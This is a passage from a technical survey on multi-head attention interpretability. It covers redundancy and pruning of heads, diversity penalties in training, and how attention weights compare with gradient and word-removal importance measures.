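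The result of Brunner and colleagues shows that some differences in attention have no effect on the rest of the network, but not that the head could have produced each of those attention distributions on that text. This still undermines inferences from the distance between distributions, because two distributions that are far apart may produce identical outputs when applied to the same value vectors. A researcher has to check the outputs to know whether they do.

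Brunner and colleagues also propose removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts approach 128 tokens. The peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

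However, effective attention is hard to read as a measure of each token's importance, because its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In the three-token example, every distribution with an output of 1 has the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). That includes the distribution with all its weight on the middle token, even though effective attention gives the third token twice as much weight as the middle one. Effective attention is better suited to checking whether two distributions are equivalent than to deciding which token mattered.

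Another option is to build networks whose attention weights are identifiable. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave each head value vectors of 512 entries and added the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In a single-layer review classifier, this made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 entries, accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 80.3% for the standard design. However, the larger value vectors also add parameters, and classifying reviews is a simple task, so this result is weak evidence of whether the design would suit a language model.

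### Removing heads

Removing heads and measuring how the model's performance changes is a more direct test of whether heads duplicate one another's work. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with an English-to-French translation model and with BERT. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. Most layers could even work with a single head. The main exception was the last layer of attention from the translation to the source text, where keeping only the best head lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, by more than 13 points from 36.

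Far fewer heads could be removed together than one at a time. Removing heads in order of estimated importance, Michel and colleagues could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, after which it fell sharply. Kadem and Zheng (2026) give the likely reason in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. A head that looks useless when removed alone may therefore be doing important work that another head can also do.

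In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model, which lost only 0.15 BLEU. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. The last heads removed tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation.

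Voita and colleagues held the decoder fixed so that it couldn't take over the work of the removed heads, but the remaining encoder heads could adapt. This is probably one reason they could remove many more heads than Michel and colleagues, who did no further training. Ten encoder heads were enough for the task after retraining, but because those ten could adapt, the other 38 may still have been contributing before they were removed.

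*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect spare heads. It studies a simplified model in which the relevant information varies along F hidden features. With H heads, about H − F can be removed without much loss, which leaves roughly one head per feature. The result requires fewer features than heads. Nobody knows how many features natural language has in this sense, but there are surely more than there are heads in one layer, so the calculation can't tell us how many heads a language model needs.

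Whether a model needs a given head also depends on the text it is processing. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code from GitHub. Setting its value vectors to zero makes the model much worse at predicting the code. A researcher who tested the model only on Wikipedia would wrongly conclude that it doesn't need this head.

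When Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time, removing those with a large weight on the opening marker had little effect on MMLU scores. They also removed many such heads together without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B.

The same removals did much more damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out an answer. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 26.3% in Gemma-3-4B and from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 71.5% to 66.7% in Gemma-3-12B. Choosing what to remove by sink score still worked better than the two alternatives that Sok and colleagues tried, which were to choose by the size of the parameters or by a mix of parameter size and activity. Both alternatives led to even lower GSM8K scores in all four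 models.

So the sink heads as a group were not useless, at least in Qwen3-4B. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, so one possible explanation is that some of them are active when a model works through a calculation. Another is that small errors accumulate over a long written answer but not in a single multiple-choice response. Measuring the same heads' attention on GSM8K would help distinguish these explanations.

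A large weight on a sink is only one sign of inactivity. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) scores heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their weights, then zeroes all the heads that look inactive together. The broader scoring is a better test for models such as GPT-OSS, whose softmax includes an extra term that can absorb unneeded weight. Sok and colleagues note that in such models the sink score could be low for every head and so no longer useful for ranking them.

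### Comparing heads by their parameters

Attention maps and the effects of removing heads both vary with the text, but a head's parameters are fixed after training, so several researchers compare the parameters directly.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the directions that heads read from and write to. In GPT-2 small, token vectors have 768 entries, but each head's query, key, value and output matrices use only a 64-dimensional subspace. To compare two subspaces, find the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those, and so on for all 64. The Projection Kernel adds up the squared cosines:

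PK = Σᵢ cos²θᵢ

The score runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they are the same. Two random subspaces of this size score 64²/768 on average, or about 5.3, which is a better baseline than zero.

In a small two-layer model, the kernel was high for the pairs linking two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, and low for all other pairs. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the query. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which requires information from previous-token heads. The high scores mean that the induction head's keys read from directions that the earlier heads write to. These heads work together, but they have different attention maps and do different jobs. Finding heads that do the same job would require comparing the same kind of matrix in each head, such as their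 output matrices.

In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) compare how heads attend to tokens by comparing the product of each head's query and key matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ. A head's score for two tokens depends on the matrices only through this product. Rotating the queries and keys in the same way changes both matrices but leaves every score the same, so comparing the products ignores such differences. O'Neill and colleagues then calculate an effective rank, which is highest when all the heads' products are perpendicular to one another and equally large.

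The effective rank was 98.9% of the maximum for a 2.5-billion-parameter model with 18 heads per layer, and 86.2% for a version with multi-query attention, where all the heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix. After the researchers subtracted the average product, which removes what all the heads have in common, the figures were 94.0% and 91.0%.

Centring always removes one dimension, so if the percentages are shares of the 18 heads, the highest possible centred score is 17/18, or 94.4%. Standard attention drops from 98.9% to 94.0%, which is almost at this ceiling, so the drop probably isn't evidence of hidden similarity. The rise for multi-query attention is more informative. O'Neill and colleagues interpret it as compensation, in which queries become more varied because the heads must share keys. The figures show that these heads have a large common component and otherwise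 differ considerably, but not that sharing keys caused the variety.

Large random matrices also score high on this measure, because they are nearly perpendicular to one another. An effective rank of 98.9% could therefore come from heads that have learned distinct roles or from heads whose differences hardly matter. The heads could also attend to the same tokens, since their attention on real text depends on how the products act on the vectors that occur there.

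*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that ran about 30,000 tokens of web text through Llama 3.1 8B and used linear regression to predict one head's key vectors from those of other heads. With five well-chosen heads as predictors, the mean R², the share of variation that the regression explains, was 0.76. With three it was 0.71, and a single head gave an R² above 0.5 for three quarters of the pairs of heads. Before training, the average R² for a single predictor was below 0.05, so the model learns this redundancy.

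Two heads can rank tokens differently even when one head's keys are a linear transformation of the other's, because their queries can differ. This is how one head's keys can be highly predictable from another's while the products of their query and key matrices are nearly perpendicular. In the OLMo-2 model, the key subspaces within a layer increasingly overlapped during training, while the value subspaces stayed nearly perpendicular. Heads in a layer thus seem to share much of the information that determines which tokens they attend to, but to take different content from those tokens.

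The researchers also tested the redundancy by storing only some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the rest. This halved the memory required, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing keys did much less harm than reconstructing values. An R² of 0.76 leaves almost a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the drop in accuracy shows that some of this unexplained variation matters.

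### One function spread over several heads

All these methods treat the head as the natural unit of comparison, which it may not be. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis of attention superposition, that one function can be spread over several heads and one head can take part in several functions. They cite earlier work on successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help to form acronyms and copy text.

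To separate the functions, researchers trained a replacement for each attention layer to reproduce the layer's output as closely as possible. The replacement has very small heads, about 6,000 per layer in Pythia-160M instead of 12, and 32,000 in Llama 3.1 8B instead of 32. Each small head writes along a single direction, and only 64 or 128 of them are active for any token. Because so few can be active at once, training tends to produce small heads that each do one recognisable thing.

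About 25% of the resulting units drew on several of the original heads. One, an induction unit in Pythia-160M, predicts "you" when the same phrase has appeared before. Two heads in the same layer split its work almost equally, and both also perform induction in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, several units combine to do arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", one unit responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

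The 25% figure depends on the method. He and colleagues require each unit to write along one direction, so a function that needs several directions must appear as several units. A replacement with a different number of small heads might also split the work another way. The figure still implies that most units belong mainly to one head, so the head is a useful though imperfect unit of comparison.

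When a function is split across heads, comparing the heads one by one can give the wrong answer. Suppose two heads each put 0.4 of their weight on the token used for a shared function, and the other 0.6 on different tokens for unrelated functions. Their JSD is 0.416, 60% of the maximum, and their cosine similarity is only 0.31. A researcher would probably conclude that the heads do different work, and removing either head alone might seem to confirm that the shared function doesn't depend on it. A fairer test would be to remove both together, or to compare the sum of their outputs with the sum from another group of heads.

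## Training attention heads to differ

Two attention heads can learn to do the same work under ordinary training, so some researchers add a term to the training loss that penalizes similarity between heads. These terms change attention maps, and in some models they also improve accuracy. They don't necessarily make the model easier to interpret, and few researchers have tested whether they do. The most thorough tests come from a method that makes the vectors the attention weights apply to less alike, without penalizing the weights themselves.

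Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. With a diversity term, the loss becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × similarity between heads.

The constant λ sets how much the task loss may rise in exchange for a given drop in similarity. The choice of similarity measure matters because training may reduce the measure in an unintended way. For example, if the measure is the covariance between two heads' attention weights, training can reduce it by making every head uniform instead of moving the heads to different tokens, because a uniform head has zero covariance with any other head. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses a covariance penalty and warns that the query and key projections can shrink towards zero, which leaves attention uniform. To prevent this, the method also penalises heads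 with low variance.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The best-known diversity terms come from Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*. This is the translation work that led Clark and colleagues to expect more variety among BERT's heads than they found. It defines three disagreement scores for a layer of H heads:

D(value vectors) = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Vᵢ, Vⱼ)

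D(positions) = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢ ⊙ Aⱼ|

D(outputs) = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

Vᵢ, Aᵢ and Oᵢ are the value vectors, attention map and output of head i. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two maps, and the paper describes the measure as the sum of these products. Training maximises the disagreement score together with the likelihood of the correct translation, with λ set to 1.

Li and colleagues first added the terms to the encoder of a Chinese-to-English transformer with eight heads per layer. After training, they measured all three kinds of disagreement and reported e^D so that higher values mean more disagreement.

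| Term added | BLEU | Value-vector score | Position score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.13 | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| Value vectors | 24.64 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| Positions | 24.42 | 0.882 | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| Outputs | 24.78 | 0.989 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

Each term improved translation, but combining them gave no further gain: the combinations scored from 24.38 to 24.73 BLEU. Using the output term in the decoder as well raised BLEU to 24.85 and slowed training by 12%. The output term also helped a larger model and a second language pair, with gains of 0.5 to 0.9 BLEU over the matching baselines. The paper gives a single score for each setting, so the ranking of the three terms may partly reflect chance. It measures translation quality and disagreement between heads, but doesn't test whether the heads became easier to interpret.

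### What a position score of 0.007 means

Li and colleagues inferred from the baseline's position score of 0.007 that almost all the heads attend to the same positions. The printed formula does not support this. Averaging the products over all pairs of heads gives the same result as averaging the maps first and then squaring:

(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢ ⊙ Aⱼ| = Σ (entries of the average map)²

The position score therefore depends only on the average map, which can be the same whether or not the heads agree. The next table applies the formula to made-up heads in a 24-token sentence. These values do not appear in the paper, and the researchers' code may normalise the score differently.

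| Eight heads, for every query token | Sum of squares | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| All uniform, and so identical | 1 | 0.37 |
| Each spread evenly over three tokens of its own | 1 | 0.37 |
| Each on a single token, all different | 3 | 0.05 |
| All spread evenly over the same five tokens | 4.8 | 0.008 |
| Each on a single token, three on the same one and five on others | 5.25 | 0.005 |
| All on the same single token | 24 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

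Identical uniform heads score 0.37, while focused heads that never share a token score 0.05. The score reflects both how diffuse the heads are and how much they disagree, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that heads attend to different places. The reported 0.007 falls between the values in the fourth row, where all the heads are identical, and the fifth, where they attend to six different tokens.

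Sentence length also affects the score, because the formula adds up the rows of the map. In a sentence of 40 tokens, eight heads that each attend to a different single token score exp(−5), or 0.007. The highest possible score is 0.37 at any length, although the paper gives 1.0 as the maximum for all three scores.

The conclusion depends on the normalisation. The code cannot have averaged over query tokens, because no score could then fall below 0.37, and the reported scores do. But if |·| were the square root of the sum of squared products, eight identical heads on one token would score exp(−√24) in a 24-token sentence, which is also 0.007. That would make the inference more reasonable, although the paper describes a plain sum.

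The position term raised the score to 0.219, but under the printed formula its effect on the heads is also unclear. In a 24-token sentence, eight heads can't score above 0.05 if each attends to a single token, so at least some heads must have spread their attention over several tokens. They could have spread it over different parts of the sentence or just become diffuse. The baseline's first layer scored 0.040 and its other five between 0.002 and 0.009, and here too the first layer's heads may disagree more or may only be more diffuse.

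The output scores also need careful interpretation because the formula includes each head's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Eight perpendicular outputs therefore score exp(−1/8), or 0.882, almost the same as the baseline's 0.881. Li and colleagues describe the outputs as almost perpendicular after training with the output term, when the score was 0.997. By the formula, however, the outputs were already perpendicular on average without the term. The 0.997 score implies a mean cosine of about −0.14 between different heads, close to the lowest possible value for eight vectors, −1/7. The term therefore made the heads' outputs point away from one another until they nearly cancelled. The baseline's near-zero average similarity fits the researchers' broader suggestion that heads differ mainly in the content they encode, though strong positive and negative similarities between pairs could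 also offset each other to give that average.

### Orthogonality penalties

An earlier penalty acts on the attention distributions directly. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, built a recurrent classifier that computes 30 attention distributions for each text. With these as the rows of a matrix A, the penalty is

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ − I. Each off-diagonal entry of AAᵀ is the dot product of two distributions, so overlap between heads raises the penalty. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one head's squared weights, which equals 1 only if the head puts all its weight on one token. The penalty therefore also makes diffuse attention costly.

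This second effect can dominate. Thirty identical uniform heads on a text of 100 words have a penalty of about 29.5, of which the overlap between heads contributes less than 0.1. If all thirty focused entirely on the same word, the penalty would rise to 870. It would fall to zero only if each focused entirely on a different word, which is impossible in a text with fewer than 30 words. The penalty therefore pushes heads strongly towards sharper attention, and towards different words as they sharpen.

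Lin and colleagues wanted each head's attention to be sharper. They had first tried to maximise the KL divergence between the heads' attention distributions, but training was unstable, perhaps because this drove so many weights close to zero. Maximising KL divergence also doesn't encourage each head to focus.

The penalty raised accuracy from 61.7% to 64.2% at predicting Yelp ratings and from 79.3% to 80.5% at predicting Twitter users' age groups from their tweets. It made little difference on a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence on interpretability is a set of heat maps. In one randomly chosen tweet, the model without the penalty put much of its attention on "it", while the model with the penalty focused on "mail-replies spam". The second map looks more sensible, but nobody tested whether those words had more influence on the prediction. Because the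 penalty directly rewards sharp attention, it will tend to produce sharper heat maps whether or not they are more faithful.

Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations*, added the same penalty to a similar classifier, but accuracy fell on all six of their datasets, for example from 90.0% to 87.4% on film reviews. A penalty on similar head outputs, the kind that worked best for Li and colleagues, reduced accuracy more, for example from 97.3% to 83.1% on Reuters news.

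The classifier's design may be part of the reason. Mehta and colleagues normalise each attention score to between −1 and 1, so no word can have more than e², or 7.4, times the weight of another. In a review of 118 words, the average length in their main Yelp dataset, the largest possible weight is about 0.06. The diagonal part of the penalty therefore stays close to its maximum whatever the heads attend to. The design can't explain the damage from the output penalty, though, so diversity may not have helped on these tasks.

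### Making the hidden states differ

Mohankumar and colleagues argue that attention explains so little in many recurrent classifiers because the hidden states, which serve as the value vectors, are very similar to one another. They therefore changed the hidden states instead of the weights. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

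conicity = (1/m) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

In classifiers built with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. The Diversity LSTM adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity by 71% to 93%. This makes the hidden states differ more from one another, so it matters more which of them receives the weight. It doesn't make attention distributions differ from one another, because each text still has only one.

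The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose by an average of about 65% in relative terms across the datasets. Much of this average comes from two datasets with very low initial correlations, which rose from 0.16 to 0.70 and from 0.19 to 0.58. The median relative gain was about 31%, and the mean correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Researchers disagree about whether gradients are a fair standard for attention.

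Other tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers erased hidden states in order of attention, the Diversity LSTM's prediction usually changed after fewer removals than the standard model's. They also trained a separate network to find small sets of words that were enough for an accurate prediction. Across eight datasets, the Diversity LSTM gave these words 54% more attention, in relative terms, than the standard model did. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the Diversity LSTM's output more, but this partly follows from the model's design, because an average of dissimilar vectors depends more on the weights.

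Human judges also preferred the new heat maps. For 200 examples from each of four datasets, three annotators per example chose which model's map better explained its prediction. They chose the Diversity LSTM's map in 62% of cases on SNLI, 72% on Yelp, 88% on pairs of questions and 99% on a simple artificial task. The 15 annotators were computer science graduates recruited in-house. Their preferences are evidence that the maps are plausible, while the erasure test is evidence about whether they are faithful.

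These results are good evidence that training can make attention more informative, usually with only a small loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5% on film reviews, though it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN articles. The new heat maps explain the Diversity LSTM's predictions but not those of an existing LSTM, which has different parameters and may rely on different words.

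### Image models

The heads of a vision transformer can attend to largely the same image patches. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* addresses this overlap without explicitly penalizing similarity. It builds on DINOv2, which trains a student network without labels by having it match a teacher network's outputs. For each image, the new method picks a random box and finds the 5 of the last layer's 16 heads that attend most to it. The student receives the whole image but uses only those five heads in that layer, and its output must match what the teacher produces from the box alone. A second loss uses the heads that attend most outside the box, and the teacher receives the image with the box masked. Both losses therefore require heads to carry information about the regions they attend to.

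Average entropy per head fell from 0.884 to 0.749, on a scale where uniform attention scores 1, while the entropy of the head-averaged map barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.917. The gap between these two entropies is the generalised JSD, rescaled. If the entropies cover the 196 patches of a standard input image, the generalised JSD rose from about 8% to 32% of its maximum for 16 heads. So the heads became more focused and more different from one another.

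The paper says that this improves interpretability. Its main quantitative evidence is that the head-averaged map matches people's outlines of objects better than DINOv2's does, with an overlap score of 67.3% versus 63.7% on ImageNet images. This shows that the map covers objects, but not that the model relied on those patches for any particular output. The test also averages the heads, so it doesn't examine them individually, even though the method was meant to make them specialise. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.3%, and training took almost twice as long. The researchers suggest that users could switch off individual heads to control what the model focuses on, but they didn't test this. Testing it would show whether the region each head attends to matches the effect of switching it off.

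Wen, Shao and Lei (2026), in *CARE*, tested influence more directly in models that distinguish similar categories, such as bird species. Each category has its own learned query, whose attention over the image patches serves as the explanation. Training penalizes the average cosine similarity between heads and the entropy of the four heads with the highest peak attention. The researchers then revealed or removed pixels in order of attention and tracked the model's confidence in the target category. If the attention map is faithful, confidence should rise quickly as pixels appear (insertion) and fall quickly as they disappear (deletion).

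With the two penalties alone, the insertion score on bird images improved, but accuracy fell from 74.1% to 73.4%. The full method reached 78.5%, almost entirely because it also learns from a teacher network, since it still reached 78.3% without the penalties. On dog breeds, the full method's insertion score rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and its deletion score improved from 0.31 to 0.29, but its deletion score on birds got slightly worse.

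These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity. Wen and colleagues always applied the two penalties together, so sharper attention could account for the better insertion score. The full method also produces a more accurate model, and a more confident model can get a higher insertion score even when the ranking of pixels is the same.

### Differences built into the design

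A designer can also make heads differ without changing the loss. *Random Wins All* (2026) describes vision models in which each head groups the image patches in its own random way. This made the features of neighbouring heads less similar, and accuracy fell when all heads had to share one grouping. But since the groupings are random, it would be hard to argue that the variety also makes the heads more interpretable.

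*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) presents distinct heads as a step towards interpretability. It describes a small language model that restricts how information passes between heads. As Kerce and Fox increased the number of heads per layer from 4 to 16, the specialisation score, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between heads, rose from 0.42 to 0.85. They interpret this as growing specialisation. However, average entropy also fell, from 3.2 to 2.1, which means the heads became more focused, and focused heads overlap less even by chance. If two heads each spread their weight evenly over k random tokens out of n, their expected cosine similarity is k/n. With 40 tokens, reducing k from 24 to 8 would raise the specialisation score from 0.4 to 0.8 without giving either head a recognisable function.

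The comparison also lacks an ordinary transformer with the same numbers of heads, so it can't show that the restricted design caused the change. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* analyses a simplified model without this restriction, in which adding heads also made some of them diverge further from the average direction. In a separate test, Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores by up to 16 after training, which made attention almost all-or-nothing and raised the loss by 16% to 27%. This suggests that much of the model's behaviour survives when attention is nearly discrete, but not that people can work out what each head does.

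| Study | What the method makes different | Evidence on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Value vectors, attention maps or outputs | None; translation quality and disagreement scores only |
| Lin and colleagues | Attention distributions, which also become sharper | Appearance of heat maps |
| Mehta and colleagues | Attention distributions or outputs | None for the penalties; accuracy only |
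| Mohankumar and colleagues | Hidden states | Gradients, erasure, shuffled weights, sufficient words and human preference |
| *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* | Image regions that heads attend to | Entropy, appearance of maps and overlap with object outlines |
| Wen and colleagues | Attention maps, which also become sharper | Insertion and deletion |
| *Random Wins All* | Patch groupings | None; accuracy and feature similarity only |
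| Kerce and Fox | Flow of information between heads | Cosine similarity, entropy and sharpened attention |

Clear or distinct attention maps are weak evidence of what heads contribute. In their review of experiments that remove heads, Kadem and Zheng report that some heads with easily readable patterns were dispensable, while some with complex patterns were critical. To test whether a diversity term makes heads easier to interpret, a researcher could train several copies of a model with and without it, keep entropy similar in both groups, and ask people to predict the effect of removing a given head from the attention maps alone. The term has helped if people make better predictions for the models trained with it.

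## Whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance

If attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also score high on other measures of how much each word affected the output. In recurrent classifiers, which researchers have tested most, the agreement is weak. The weights agree much better with the importance of the hidden states they multiply. How strongly the weak agreement for words counts against attention as an explanation depends on how reliable the other measures are, and they often disagree with one another too.

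### Correlations with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on 12 datasets, with average text lengths from 8 to 2,188 tokens. The tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, identifying a type of anaemia from hospital notes, and answering questions about news articles. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. For comparison, they trained networks with an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so each vector that reaches the attention layer depends on only one word.

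They scored every word in two ways. The gradient score measures how fast the output y changes as the word's vector xₜ gets slightly longer or shorter:

gₜ = |xₜ · ∂y/∂xₜ|

They kept the attention weights fixed in this calculation to measure how much the output depends on a word when the network attends to it as much as the heat map shows. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted the word, ran the network again and took the TVD between the old and new predictions. For each text, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each score, then averaged over texts. The ranges in this table cover the different classes in a dataset.

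| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Anaemia (hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
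| CNN (questions about articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put 68.5% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A tau of 0.65 corresponds to 82.5%, and 0.08 to 54%. The agreement on IMDB, though weak, was statistically significant in at least 99% of reviews. On SST it was significant in under 60% of sentences, mostly because SST sentences are shorter, averaging 19 tokens compared with 179 for IMDB reviews.

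Jain and Wallace acknowledge that words with negligible weights add noise to tau, but they give two reasons to doubt that noise explains the low correlations. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, typically by more than 0.2, with SNLI as an exception. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was also about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the recurrent one. Noise should have lowered those correlations too. Jain and Wallace grant that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words, and that nobody knows how high a correlation would have to be for attention to count as an explanation.

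### How context separates a position from its word

The gap between the two encoders follows largely from the formula for the gradient. Let cₛₜ be how strongly word t affects the output through hidden state s, before attention weights that hidden state. Apart from a factor that is the same for every word, the gradient score with fixed attention is

gₜ = |Σₛ αₛ cₛₜ|.

With an averaging encoder, hidden state s depends only on word s, so the sum has a single term and gₜ = αₜ|cₜₜ|. Because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, some correlation between the two is almost certain. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore a useful check that tau can detect agreement, but it isn't independent evidence that important words get high attention weights.

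With a recurrent encoder, every attention weight contributes to every word's gradient score. In the earlier example, "the film dragged", the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If each of the three hidden states responds to "film" with a strength of 0.5 and to each of the other two words with 0.25, the gradient score is 0.5 for "film" and 0.25 for "dragged", whatever the attention weights are. A heat map of the attention weights would highlight "dragged", but the output depends most on "film". The example is extreme because the hidden states are interchangeable, which the Diversity LSTM's penalty discourages.

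Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured this mixing in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They used gradients to calculate each word's share of the influence on each hidden state, then computed the entropy of those shares. In bidirectional LSTMs, the mean entropy was 71% of its maximum on IMDB, 75% on 20 Newsgroups and 93% on SST. A typical hidden state therefore depended on many words, not mainly on the one at its own position.

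They also compared attention with the importance of words and of hidden states. Across the three datasets, tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.36 for words and 0.77 to 0.80 for hidden states. Some of the agreement for hidden states is again automatic, because the gradient for a hidden state includes its attention weight as a factor. But leave-one-out scores showed the same pattern, with tau of 0.17 to 0.35 for words and 0.49 to 0.79 for hidden states. So attention ranks the hidden states fairly well in these networks. Colouring the words instead is less justified, because it also assumes that each hidden state stands for its own word.

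Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, also found a closer link to hidden states. They collected the hidden state with the highest weight in each text, then the one with the second highest, and so on, and estimated how much information each group carried about the network's output. In bidirectional LSTMs with additive attention, the groups with higher weights consistently carried more information, except when the weights were nearly equal. This gives some support to attention weights as a measure of importance, but the estimate is for a whole dataset, so the ranking could be wrong for a particular text. A hidden state can also carry information about the output that the classifier takes from elsewhere.

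### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every token some weight, so a heat map has no clear cut-off. Sparsemax instead chooses the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores, which usually makes many weights exactly zero. For the running example's scores of 0, 1 and 2, sparsemax gives weights of 0, 0 and 1. Several researchers, including Jain and Wallace, hoped that sparse weights would make better explanations, because a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the attention layer's output.

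Meister and colleagues tested whether sparser attention agrees better with other measures of words' importance and found no evidence that it does. In their bidirectional LSTMs, switching from softmax to sparsemax changed tau between attention and the words' gradients from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB, from 0.24 to 0.25 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST. In small transformers, tau fell on all three datasets, most on IMDB, from 0.67 to 0.44. When they varied the sparsity on IMDB, sparser attention agreed less with the importance of words. They suggest that a network forced to attend to few hidden states may store information from more words in each.

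The fall in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured with Kendall's tau-b, which can't reach 1 when one list has ties and the other doesn't. If 90 of 100 tokens have a weight of zero and all the gradient scores differ, the highest possible tau-b is 0.44, even if every non-zero weight is ranked correctly. Sparser attention creates more ties, so the correlation can fall without the weights becoming less accurate. This problem mostly disappears for hidden states, because a hidden state with zero weight also has zero measured importance. For hidden states, the BiLSTM's tau with sparsemax was 0.97 or higher.

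Another of their results is hard to interpret. They write that the importance scores became more evenly distributed over words as attention became sparser, but they report negative correlations (−0.41 to −0.94) between the sparsity parameter and the entropy of the scores. In their formula, a larger parameter means sparser attention, so these values imply that importance became more concentrated. They also cite a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention helped explain decisions. The argument about context still holds, because the encoder has already mixed information from different words into each hidden state, and attending to only a few hidden states doesn't separate those words.

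### Removing items in order of attention

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the items the attention layer receives by importance, regardless of what information those items contain from the rest of the text. They trained 24 classifiers on four datasets of reviews and questions, with 5 or 10 classes each. Half the networks were flat and half hierarchical. Each had a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes each item only with close neighbours, or no encoder. In the hierarchical networks, they altered only the sentence-level weights.

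To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Removing "dragged" from the running example would leave weights of 0.27 and 0.73 on the other two words. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the output might change for that reason alone.

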